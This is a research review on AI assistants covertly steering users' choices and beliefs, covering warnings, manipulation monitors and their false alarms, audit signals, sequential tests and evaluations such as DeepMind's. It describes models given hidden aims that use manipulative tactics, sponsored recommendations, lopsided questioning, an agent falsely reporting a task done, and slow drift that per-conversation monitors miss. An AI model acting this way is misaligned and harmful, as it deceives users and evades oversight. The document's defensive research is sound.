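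Warnings seem to work by making people think of objections. The effect was large, at 0.92 standard deviations, when the topic would soon affect the audience, as a new exam would affect students, and about zero when it wouldn't. It also vanished when researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the appeal. This is discouraging for everyday use, because people often ask an assistant about small purchases while busy with something else. Every appeal in these studies also contradicted an opinion the audience already held. An assistant that favours one of five comparable coffees doesn't contradict any such opinion, so a warned user may have no objections to think of.

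### A warning before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand tested their short warning about AI persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The model argued against each person's starting view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle.

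Before the conversation, the warned group read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". The group also read that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may emphasise one side of an issue.

People who weren't warned moved about 8 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance.

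In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the model would argue, but this had no detectable extra benefit. People can probably tell which way a model is arguing within a reply or two anyway when it argues against their opinion. Older research by Wood and Quinn also found similar resistance whether people were warned about the intent to persuade, the position, or both.

The stable trust scores are reassuring, but they don't show that warned people would still accept honest arguments. Warned people may well accept them, since in *Just the Facts* a warning did not detectably make the AI less effective at debunking conspiracy theories. Unfortunately, if good evidence still persuades people after a warning, well-chosen true facts might still steer them too.

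In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a lesson instead of a warning. About half of their 274 participants played the part of a language model in training, choosing the next word or the answer that would earn a higher reward. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a charity fundraiser, a chatbot that asked for money without a specific cause, or a hotel-booking assistant that promoted "Featured" hotels.

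The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If 40% of people would have been persuaded without it, about 28% would be with it. The result was barely statistically significant, and the charity also persuaded fewer people after the lesson. The hotel assistant came closest to covert steering, yet people who had taken the lesson rated it as more ethical than those who hadn't, which would be surprising if they had seen through it.

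### Resisting without noticing

An alert during the conversation can point to a particular reply. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a program that reads each reply and shows an animated dog beside the chat. When the program suspects manipulation, the dog barks, and the user sees which kind it suspects and a question to think about.

In one study, 150 people in five groups of 30 used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human experiences, slipped in an unrequested topic or encouraged something harmful. The user then faced a choice each time. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

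| Group | Followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts the user had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alerts reliably reduced how often people followed the chatbot. But 80% of all participants flagged nothing, and people who got these alerts flagged hardly more than those who got no help. When asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, the group with these alerts gave an average rating of 3.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 in the group without help.

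A person can resist in this way without concluding that anyone manipulated them. In the hotel choice, the chatbot called one hotel "a boutique gem" and described its rival in a single plain sentence, although the "gem" had lower ratings and cost more. Half of the people without help chose the "gem", compared with 13% of those who got alerts they could dismiss. The alerts may have just prompted people to look at the ratings and prices, and a person can pick the cheaper, better-rated hotel on that basis without suspecting the chatbot. Like Carla with her sister's coffee, they resist because their choice is based on something other than the advice.

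People may have flagged few messages simply because clicking a flag takes effort and they saw no point in flagging a message the monitor had just warned them about. The low ratings afterwards count somewhat against this explanation, because giving a rating took no extra initiative.

With only 30 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 18-percentage-point gap between the dismissable alerts and no help remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but a rough calculation puts the true reduction between 8 and 28 points. The dismissable alerts also did best of the four interventions, so a repeat would probably find a smaller effect. Alerts that required a written answer did worse than dismissable ones, but that difference could be chance. The briefings may also have helped.

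The experiment had no group with a neutral chatbot, so it is unclear how many of the suggestions people would have accepted anyway. The alerts may also have made people less willing to accept suggestions in general, including good ones. The compliance measure would not detect this, because it covers only the choices that followed a planned manipulation.

People who said afterwards that they trusted AI more had followed the chatbot more often and reported less manipulation. These correlations were modest, and the conversation itself could have influenced the answers, but they suggest that the users who most need an alert may be the least likely to think they need one.

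### Revealing the hidden aim

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave users far more information in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In their experiment, 488 people asked an AI for advice on a topic they were fairly unsure about. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, such as getting someone who asked about managing money to make high-risk decisions.

After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant words, explained the tactic and showed the hidden aim it might serve.

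People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Trust in the AI's good intentions was also lower with the disclosures, at 3.5 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale, which is sensible because the assistant really was manipulating them.

This is closer to a best case than a test of a working product, because the interface had access to the AI's plan, which listed the tactic and aim for each reply. An independent monitor would have to infer both from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this on 100 replies and gave up. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately about what the replies contained, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance.

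Even with this help, people challenged the AI about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. More often they disputed a claim, said that the advice didn't fit their situation or asked for specifics. About 40% of messages showed no resistance. People who went along more often also moved further towards the hidden aim, but this may be because those who were harder to persuade argued more.

### What a monitor costs when the assistant is honest

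*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 participants hired a job candidate, gave a coding assistant access to files, chose a business strategy and picked an investment fund. For some of them, a second language model followed the conversation and sent private advice when it detected possible manipulation, but it could not block anything. Half of the conversations involved an honest assistant, so the experiment also shows the harm false alarms do.

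Assistants with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without the monitor and 30.4% of the time with it, even though the monitor was a weaker model than the assistant. The benefit was smallest in the hiring task, where it could be due to chance.

When the assistant was honest, the monitor made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the appropriate decision. In the hiring task, it tended to misclassify a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged an honest recommendation of the fund with the best expected return as suspicious, which encouraged cautious users to choose a worse fund.

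Whether the monitor does more good than harm depends on how common steering is. Suppose a share *p* of conversations involve steering and every bad decision does equal harm. Per 100 conversations, the monitor prevents about 35*p* bad decisions and causes about 8.6(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is about 0.2, so the monitor helps overall only if more than about one conversation in five involves steering. The true threshold may be lower, because some of the "bad" decisions were harmless. In the file-access task, users often offered to upload particular files instead of opening a whole folder. But if steering is rare, a monitor has to raise far fewer false alarms than this one to be worth using.

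### Why other warnings failed

These results seem to conflict with the "Sponsored" labels that barely helped e-book buyers and the warnings that didn't protect people from biased autocomplete.

| Experiment | What people learned | When | What they could rely on instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI may persuade or be one-sided | Before the conversation | Their existing opinion | Attitude change about halved |
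| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, dismissable alerts | Type of manipulation suspected | Just after the reply | For hotels, ratings and prices | Followed suggestions 18 points less often |
| Smith and colleagues | Tactic and hidden aim | From the third reply | Their existing opinion, though often a weak one | 78% less belief change |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Suspected manipulation and how to respond | During the conversation | Candidate profiles, fund odds and fees | Hidden goals succeeded 35 points less often |
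| E-book labels | Which books were sponsored | Before and during | Mostly the chatbot's own descriptions | No reliable change |
| Autocomplete warnings | That the suggestions were biased | Before or after writing | Their earlier opinion | No reduction |

The e-book labels may well have failed because buyers had little information besides the chatbot's descriptions. Timing and vagueness don't explain the failure, since the labels stayed on screen and named exactly the right books. People who distrust a political argument can keep the opinion they had, and people who distrust a hotel recommendation can compare ratings. But a reader who distrusts the chatbot's praise for one novel still has to choose among five, all described by the same chatbot. Clients whose advisers admit a conflict of interest have a similar problem.

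This doesn't explain the autocomplete result, because those writers had earlier opinions to rely on. But they were busy writing an essay, and Wood and Quinn found that distraction can cancel the effect of a warning. Low stakes could also have reduced the effect of the e-book labels, since warnings did little in the older studies when the topic hardly mattered to people. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving some e-book buyers independent reviews along with the labels.

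The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The e-book data are consistent with a reduction of up to 15 percentage points in the 41-point steering effect. That is a little over a third of the effect, close to the low end of Orchinik and Rand's range.

### After months of warnings

People get used to warnings, and someone who used an assistant for a year would see the same kind of alert many times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which repeated warnings lost their effect, though changing their appearance slowed the decline. Nobody has shown how quickly this happens with alerts about AI steering. Smith and colleagues designed their interface with this problem in mind, so it interrupts users only once and leaves the rest for them to open, but they didn't test whether the protection lasts.

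People may forget a single warning. In the studies Wood and Quinn pooled, the persuasive appeal came within 15 minutes of the warning. A notice that a user reads when signing up would probably do little 30 weeks later.

False alarms would accumulate too. In the group with dismissable alerts, the AI Watchdog program caught about 87% of the planned manipulations but also reacted to about 23% of the other replies, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.9. That is much better than the 0.5 estimated for people facing the e-book chatbot's strong persuasion, although the researchers had given the program definitions of the tactics they planted. But someone who read 20 honest replies a day would see four or five false alarms, and would probably soon ignore the alerts. False alarms made some individual decisions worse in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, but whether they wear down trust in a monitor over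 months is untested. Participants in that experiment rated their trust in the monitor at 3.9 out of 5, but after only four tasks.

Slow manipulation would also be harder for these monitors to catch than anything in the experiments. The monitors check only one conversation, often one reply at a time, and even DISARM's running summary covers only the current chat. If an assistant recommended its partner's coffee slightly more often each month, a monitor with no record of earlier months could not detect the increase.

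The user also has to trust whoever runs the monitor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the monitor "a second layer of persuasion" because it changes what people choose. In their experiment, it did so without making people more aware of manipulation. There is evidence that a mistaken monitor can mislead people. Wachowiak and colleagues' monitor made investors too cautious, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which an erroneous monitor turned people away from accurate information.

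Someone could deliberately misuse a monitor, though so far this is only a concern. A monitor reads every message, so its operator could learn which users are easiest to steer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want monitors to run on the user's own device and to undergo independent audits. Their prototype still sends each exchange to a model that the researchers host.

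## Signals that reveal steering the user has not noticed

Somebody has to keep records of an assistant's advice and compare them to detect a slow change. The signals below are proposals. Some have appeared in single-session experiments, but no experiment described so far has shown that they reveal slow manipulation in everyday use. Each also has an innocent explanation, so a signal is only a reason to investigate.

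### What the assistant writes

In the e-book experiment, sponsored books got longer, more enthusiastic descriptions and far fewer caveats than their rivals. Most readers didn't notice, but software can measure such differences over thousands of answers.

| Proposed signal | Measure | Data needed | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal length | Average words about the partner's product minus average words about its rivals | Full answers and a list of partners | More information exists about that product | Compare with the length of independent reviews |
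| Unequal caveats | Share of descriptions that mention a drawback, partner against rivals | Same | The rivals have more drawbacks | List each product's known faults and count the omissions |
| Unequal warmth | Readers' ratings of tone, with product names removed | Same, plus raters | The product suits the request better | Have other raters judge how well each product fits |
| Recommendations that follow a third party's interest | Change in how often the assistant recommends a product when its seller starts or stops paying | Repeated identical requests, and knowledge of who pays | The product improved at the same time | Change only who benefits and ask again |

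Recommendations that change with a third party's interests are the most telling of these signals, because honest advice shouldn't depend on who gets paid. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests for a similar dependence with its "Donation Bet", in which a model estimates a quantity after reading that its answer will decide who receives a donation. In one version, a high estimate benefits a good cause and a low one benefits a bad cause, and the other version reverses this. The correct answer is the same in both versions, so a consistent difference between the model's estimates is bias. An auditor could likewise ask for a running shoe recommendation many times, changing only which seller pays commission.

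The user's needs have to stay fixed in such a comparison, which is easiest when the user sets a rule that anyone can check. In one task from *AgentDecept* (2026), an AI agent has to move every item rated below 4.2 out of a shopping cart, including a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. If the umbrella is still in the cart when the agent reports that it has finished, the agent has broken the rule. A request for "a comfortable shoe" is much harder to check because comfort is a matter of taste.

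An assistant can also influence which needs the user states. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, illustrates this with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the rival is better on another feature, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about comfort answers "wearing comfort", and so does a user who cares most about the omitted feature but values comfort over battery life. Both get the sponsored pair, which is the better choice only for the first user. The two conversations are identical, so no one can tell from a transcript which user got bad advice.

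Li tested this with simulated users and invented products. When instructions told the model to ask such lopsided questions, a separate recommender that didn't know about the sponsorship chose the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, compared with 40% after neutral questions. Another AI model reviewed 20 of these conversations and judged every final recommendation consistent with the user's answers. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit but told the model to remain helpful, changed no choices. The experiment is small and artificial, but it suggests that an auditor should also check whether an assistant asks about the features on which competing products do better than the sponsored one.

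A model can favour a seller even if nobody at the assistant's firm intended it. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), adding several kinds of praise to a software tool's description made two small AI models choose it 43 to 44 percentage points more often. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered models' accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points. Models can also favour one of two neutral listings because of its position, whether first or second. The user still gets poor advice, but the remedy is to stop sales copy from influencing the model. To distinguish these biases from deliberate steering, an auditor can rewrite every listing in the same plain style, shuffle the order and check whether the model still favours the firm's partner.

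Users can check a recommendation by asking the assistant for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short additions to a user's request on 12 models that sometimes recommended sponsored options. Asking for a comparison reduced sponsored recommendations the most, cutting GPT-4o's rate from 45% to zero and bringing ten of the models to within one percentage point of zero. A recommendation that disappears when the user asks for a comparison is suspicious, although the first answer may just have been careless. The check is less useful if the assistant also chooses which products and features to compare.

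### What the user chooses

| Proposed signal | Measure | Data needed | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a recorded baseline | Partner's current share of purchases minus its earlier share | Purchases or written preferences from before the user relied on the assistant | A better product, a lower price or changed needs | Compare with similar buyers who don't use the assistant |
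| Fewer options considered | Number of products the user looks at before choosing | Browsing or conversation logs | The user has learned what they like | See whether the number recovers for unfamiliar kinds of product |
| Reversals after disclosure or independent advice | Share of choices that users change on learning who paid, or on hearing a second opinion | The original choice and a real chance to change it | Annoyance at the payment, or a poor second adviser | Give users of a neutral assistant the same second opinion |

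A baseline is most useful if it dates from before the user started asking the assistant for advice, because a later one may already reflect some steering. California's definition of undue influence also considers departures from a person's earlier intentions or habits. Written preferences are more useful here than purchase records because they can explain a departure. If a user wrote in January that price mattered most and buys an expensive partner brand in June, an auditor can ask what changed.

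A shrinking list of options is an ambiguous sign of steering, because many people use an assistant to narrow their search. It would be more suspicious if the user stopped considering one particular rival option that still met all their stated needs.

People may not reverse their choices even after strong steering. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had preferred their book to a dollar after strong persuasion still kept it when they learned the truth. A low rate of reversals would therefore be only weak evidence that an assistant isn't steering its users, though a high rate would still be evidence that it is.

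### How the user relies on the assistant

| Proposed signal | Measure | Data needed | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer other sources consulted | Share of decisions for which the user consults anyone or anything else | A diary or browsing history | The assistant has earned the user's trust | Test its accuracy on questions with known answers |
| More decisions handed over | Share of requests that ask what to do instead of asking for information | Conversation logs | Convenience, especially when little is at stake | Look separately at expensive and cheap decisions |
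| Discouragement of second opinions | Share of answers that argue against asking someone else | Conversation logs | The other source really is unreliable | Compare topics where a partner gains with topics where none does |

An honest assistant could produce the first two of these signals just by being good at its job. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people who chose their own topics became more willing to discuss personal issues with an AI, although nobody was trying to steer them. Growing reliance mainly indicates how much harm steering could do if it began.

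An assistant discouraging second opinions is better evidence of steering because the behavior is the assistant's own. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lonely user whose assistant has a hidden incentive to increase dependence and offers to be "the one place you come to". An assistant can also discourage second opinions less openly, by answering every question so completely that asking someone else seems pointless, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from good service.

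### How many purchases would show steering

In the example of a weekly choice among five comparable products, a user picks the partner's product 20% of the time without steering. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the assistant raises this to 40% at once and holds it there. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which factories used for quality control, was developed for such problems and lets someone check the evidence after every purchase.

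A purchase of the partner's product is twice as likely with steering as without it (40% against 20%). Any other purchase is 0.75 times as likely (60% against 80%). Multiplying these factors together gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the whole record is with steering than without. It is easier to add their logarithms:

- partner's product: ln 2 = 0.693
- any other product: ln 0.75 = −0.288

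The test raises an alarm when the total reaches ln 100, or about 4.6, because the record is then 100 times as likely with steering as without. Under steering, the average gain per purchase is

0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288 ≈ 0.105

The total therefore takes about 4.6/0.105 ≈ 44 purchases to reach the threshold, which is most of a year for one user.

| Purchases so far | Partner purchases needed for an alarm | Expected without steering | Expected with steering |
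|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Seven partner purchases in a row would trigger an alarm, but such a run is extremely unlikely. Individual waiting times vary by roughly 30 weeks around the average, so some steered users would wait well over a year for an alarm.

An auditor who pools the purchases of 1,000 users gets 1,000 pieces of evidence a week. If the assistant is steering all of them, the expected total after the first week is about 105, far above 4.6. The auditor can therefore detect within a week steering that would take one person most of a year to detect.

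Gradual steering takes longer to detect, even for an auditor. If the partner's share rises by one percentage point a week, as in the original version of the example, the share in the early weeks is closer to 20% than to 40%. The auditor's total would fall at first, and on average it would not reach the threshold until week 18. A test designed to detect a share of 25% would reach its threshold in about week five. An auditor looking for slow manipulation should therefore test for a small effect, or run several tests for effects of different sizes and set a stricter threshold for each.

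### The 1% bound and its assumptions

If nobody is steering the user, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most 1%. To see why, suppose many gamblers each start with $1 and stop if they reach $100. Each week, a gambler's money doubles if the user buys the partner's product and otherwise shrinks to three-quarters. Without steering, the user has a 20% chance of buying it each week, so the game is fair (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1). If more than one in a hundred gamblers reached $100, they would hold more money than everyone had put in, which can't happen on average in a fair game.

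This result is called Ville's inequality, and *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states it in general form. The bound holds regardless of when or why someone stops monitoring, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains. A user can look at the total every week for ten years without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1%, whereas with an ordinary statistical test every extra look adds to that risk.

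The calculation assumes that purchases are independent, but real ones often aren't. Someone who likes the partner's coffee may buy it for two months and then get tired of it, which could set off the alarm without any steering. When an auditor pools purchases across users, a popular video about one brand can also change hundreds of them in the same week. The bound holds only if the unsteered probability used for each purchase is correct given everything that came before it.

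The test also assumes that the auditor knows the baseline. Suppose a discount raises the partner's honest share from 20% to 30% while the auditor still assumes 20%. Each purchase then adds an average of about 0.007 to the total, even without any steering. One user would need about 700 purchases to reach the threshold, but the pooled purchases of 1,000 users would on average pass it in the first week. Pooling therefore makes the test more sensitive to errors in the baseline as well as to steering.

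Medical statisticians faced this problem with the British family doctor Harold Shipman, whom a public inquiry found to have killed at least 215 patients. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a version of the test to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over. It would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the baseline death rate. Shipman was arrested in 1998, so most of the potential gain in early warning depended on the choice of baseline.

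Giving each event its own baseline is a partial solution. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a method that starts from each patient's risk of death. A shopping version would use a higher baseline for partner purchases during a discount. If the expected share that week were 30%, a partner purchase would add 0.575 to the total instead of 0.693, and any other purchase would subtract 0.405 instead of 0.288.

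The surgeons' method also never lets the total fall below zero. This matters when an assistant first earns a user's trust and starts steering later. In an honest first year, Wald's total would sink by about 4.8 on average, and it would take about 45 weeks of steering to bring it back to zero. Resetting the total to zero removes this delay but also the 1% lifetime bound on false alarms, so someone who monitors an honest assistant this way for long enough will eventually get one.

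Even a 1% risk of a false alarm becomes a problem when many people run the test. If 100,000 users each monitor an honest assistant, up to 1,000 of them may get a false alarm. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports a trial of similar monitoring on 1,009 family doctors. Twelve crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. The paper recommends using such a system for screening, followed by cautious investigation.

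### Predicting belief change from a transcript

Purchase records can't show whether an assistant changed someone's opinions, so an auditor might try to infer this from the conversation. Shen and colleagues tested the idea on 1,035 conversations in which people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice about topics such as investing or loneliness. They based the experiment on PUPPET, their classification of the ways an AI can manipulate people. In most versions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

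Existing methods for detecting manipulation poorly predicted how far people's beliefs moved. The researchers applied four of them, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Eight scores had practically no correlation with the size of the shift in belief, and the ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of only 0.14. A count of tactics therefore shouldn't be used to estimate harm. Detecting tactics can still be useful, since Smith and colleagues greatly reduced belief change by showing people the tactics and hidden aims.

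Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, which they call moderate. The models' average errors are less encouraging when compared with always predicting no change. That baseline would be off by 15.7 points on average, because participants' ratings moved that much on average, up or down.

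| Forecaster | Correlation with actual shift | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no change | None | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |

Only GPT-4o did clearly better than this trivial forecast. Squaring the errors, which gives large misses more weight, leads to a similar result. The typical error by that measure was 20 to 22 points, close to the shifts' standard deviation of about 22.

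Shen and colleagues infer that the content of a conversation carries information about belief change. That is plausible, but the models also saw the first rating, which is informative by itself. Someone who starts at 95, for example, has little room to move up. To find out what the conversation adds, researchers would need to compare these predictions with ones based on the first rating alone. All four models are also old as of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

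Three of the four models predicted that a person would change their mind about as accurately whether or not the assistant was manipulating them. Good advice can also change someone's mind, so even perfect predictions would not by themselves show that the assistant was manipulating the user.

### Measures of vulnerability

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure effects on people instead of features of the text. Their 120 participants completed 12 tasks in which an AI made suggestions either in neutral language or with appeals to authority, urgency, popular opinion or altruism. The researchers also followed up a day and a week later, which few such experiments do. But the measures they built from the data have serious flaws.

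The Behavioral Vulnerability Index combines compliance with the AI's suggestions, emotional reaction and one minus trust, where trust is the change in how much people say they trust AI. A participant who sees through a trick and trusts AI less therefore gets a higher vulnerability score, while one who comes to trust the AI more gets a lower score. This is backwards for slow manipulation, which depends on trust. The index averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral language, but the paper doesn't report compliance separately, so it is unclear how much more often people followed the AI's suggestions when it appealed to authority.

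Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. Asif and colleagues report a partial η² of 0.41 for framing, meaning that framing accounted for 41% of the relevant variation in the index. But their test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies a partial η² of 4 × 28.41 / (4 × 28.41 + 476), or about 0.19. They also give the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The higher figure may come from group averages, which usually correlate more strongly than individual answers, but they don't explain the difference.

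The Contextual Vulnerability Score is meant to be low for people who resist manipulation however it is framed. Its formula divides the average change in behaviour by the standard deviation of that change, then subtracts the result from one. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 for two people. If framing changes one person's behaviour by 0.05 on average and the other's by 0.30, their scores before rescaling are 0.5 and −2. The second person appears more resistant despite being much easier to influence.

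The Temporal Recovery Rate measures how quickly behaviour returns to normal, which would be useful to know about slow manipulation. But a related measure, persistence, was 0.32 after a week for neutral language and 0.61 for appeals to authority. Neutral language involves no manipulation, so persistence must also reflect something else. Participants also saw several kinds of framing, so it is hard to attribute a change a week later to any one of them.

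The Cross-Influence Coefficient is meant to measure how manipulation spreads between people. Asif and colleagues had participants read excerpts from earlier participants' reasoning, and derived the coefficient from a model of how people influenced one another. To show that manipulation spreads, they would have needed to randomly assign participants to read excerpts about either manipulated or unmanipulated decisions.

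It would be simpler and more informative to compare compliance between people who got manipulative suggestions and people who got neutral ones, then compare the two groups again a week later on similar decisions made without the AI.

### Telling steering from learning

None of these methods solves the hardest problem, which is that learning can look just like steering. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes how monitoring detected a rise in newborns with low Apgar scores, which rate a baby's health just after birth. It stresses that a signal shows only that the rate changed, and that finding the cause takes investigation. In shopping, the cause may be that an assistant introduced someone to a good product. That person then departs from their baseline purchases, considers fewer alternatives, and trusts the assistant more.

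Asking users for their reasons won't settle whether an assistant has steered them. In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, specialists justified their decisions with arguments their AI agent had given them and rarely mentioned the agent. Stopping the advice and seeing whether users go back to their old choices doesn't help much either, because people who keep buying a product may have learned to like it or may be buying it out of habit.

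Differences between users are more revealing. If an assistant's advice is honest, people with wide feet and people with narrow feet should end up with different shoes. If the assistant is steering them, they should drift towards the same partner brand despite their different needs. But if one shoe is better for almost everyone, honest advice will also lead people to the same product.

Timing can help an auditor distinguish steering from learning. If the assistant's advice changes when a seller starts paying and changes back when the payments stop, the change is hard to explain as learning. But the seller may have launched a better product on the same day, so the auditor would want to see the pattern with several sellers.

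Whether steering caused a particular purchase may also have no clear answer when a user comes to like a shoe that slanted advice led them to buy. Their fifth purchase of it is informed, but they might never have made it without the first. An auditor can estimate how many purchases steering caused across a thousand users without being able to identify which ones.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

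To collect more of these signals, an auditor has to know more about people's lives. A complete record would contain each user's conversations, purchases, written preferences and contacts with other advisers. It would be very useful to a manipulator, because it would show who rarely asks for a second opinion and which arguments have worked on them before.

An auditor can measure some signals without users' personal records, by sending requests from test accounts. These signals include the length, caveats and warmth of the assistant's answers, and often the influence of payments. Test accounts wouldn't reveal steering that depends on a long history with a particular user, unless the auditor built up such histories artificially.

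The sequential test needs little data. A program on the user's device can store the baseline and a running total, and delete each purchase after counting it. For the pooled version with a common baseline, the auditor needs only the number of users who bought the partner's product and the number who bought something else. Investigating an alarm is more invasive, because someone has to read what the assistant wrote. Users could agree to release those conversations only if an alarm occurs, but the device would have to keep them until then.

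Deleting old data protects privacy but can hide slow manipulation. If a firm keeps purchase records for only 13 weeks, an assistant that shifts choices by one point a week will never appear to have shifted them by more than about 13 points. The firm could avoid this by keeping a short summary of the original baseline, without keeping every purchase record.

Personality profiles are probably not worth collecting for this purpose. When Shen and colleagues gave their models participants' demographics and personality scores, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and actual belief change went from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's predictions improved noticeably. Records of whom else a person consults are also hard to justify, because they are among the most intrusive data on the list and the growing reliance they might show is weak evidence of steering.

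## How to test an assistant for slow steering

An experimenter can decide which users an assistant steers and when, then use the unsteered users to see what would have happened without steering, which an auditor working from everyday records has to estimate. Google DeepMind's evaluation of manipulation, published in March 2026, is a useful model for such an experiment. It measured manipulative tactics and their effects separately. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company was releasing everything other researchers need to run the same kind of study. But the evaluation tested people in a single session, so a test for slow manipulation would need a different design.

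### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave an opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they might say whether police should use live facial recognition, how they would split $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or which of two sleep supplements they preferred.

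Two groups then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. In both, the model had a hidden goal of moving people towards one side. Under "explicit steering", its instructions also required particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation. A control group read a set of cards instead. Everyone then answered again and had a chance to act on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

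Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. The team looked for eight, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and casting doubt on a person's own perception. A second language model flagged at least one of them in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These figures cover only public policy, the one domain in which the team had checked the second model's accuracy, which was about 95% on clear examples but only 57% on a set with many borderline cases.

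Efficacy is how far a model's influence changes what people believe or do. The percentages below come from the team's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people whose first answer opposed the side the model or cards favoured.

| Domain | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
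| Finance | Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Gave up bonus money for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective in finance, where the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high with explicit steering as with the cards. The ratio was 2.1 for public policy and 1.4 for health. Steering reliably changed what people did with their money only in finance.

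The cards also favoured one side, so these results show only what a conversation adds to slanted cards, not the whole effect of steering. The whole effect could be much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than reading a static AI-written message, which made conversation 41% more persuasive. That implies about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message, so comparing the two would miss most of the conversation's influence. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users, which may partly explain why the model seemed to have little effect there.

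Participants' responses in India differed reliably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons combined the steered groups with the control group, so they don't show that steering worked better in any one country.

### Why more tactics did not mean more influence

In public policy, explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as non-explicit steering, but the two did not differ reliably on any of the four measured outcomes. People who saw appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side, while those who saw attacks on an out-group, or attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them, were more likely to.

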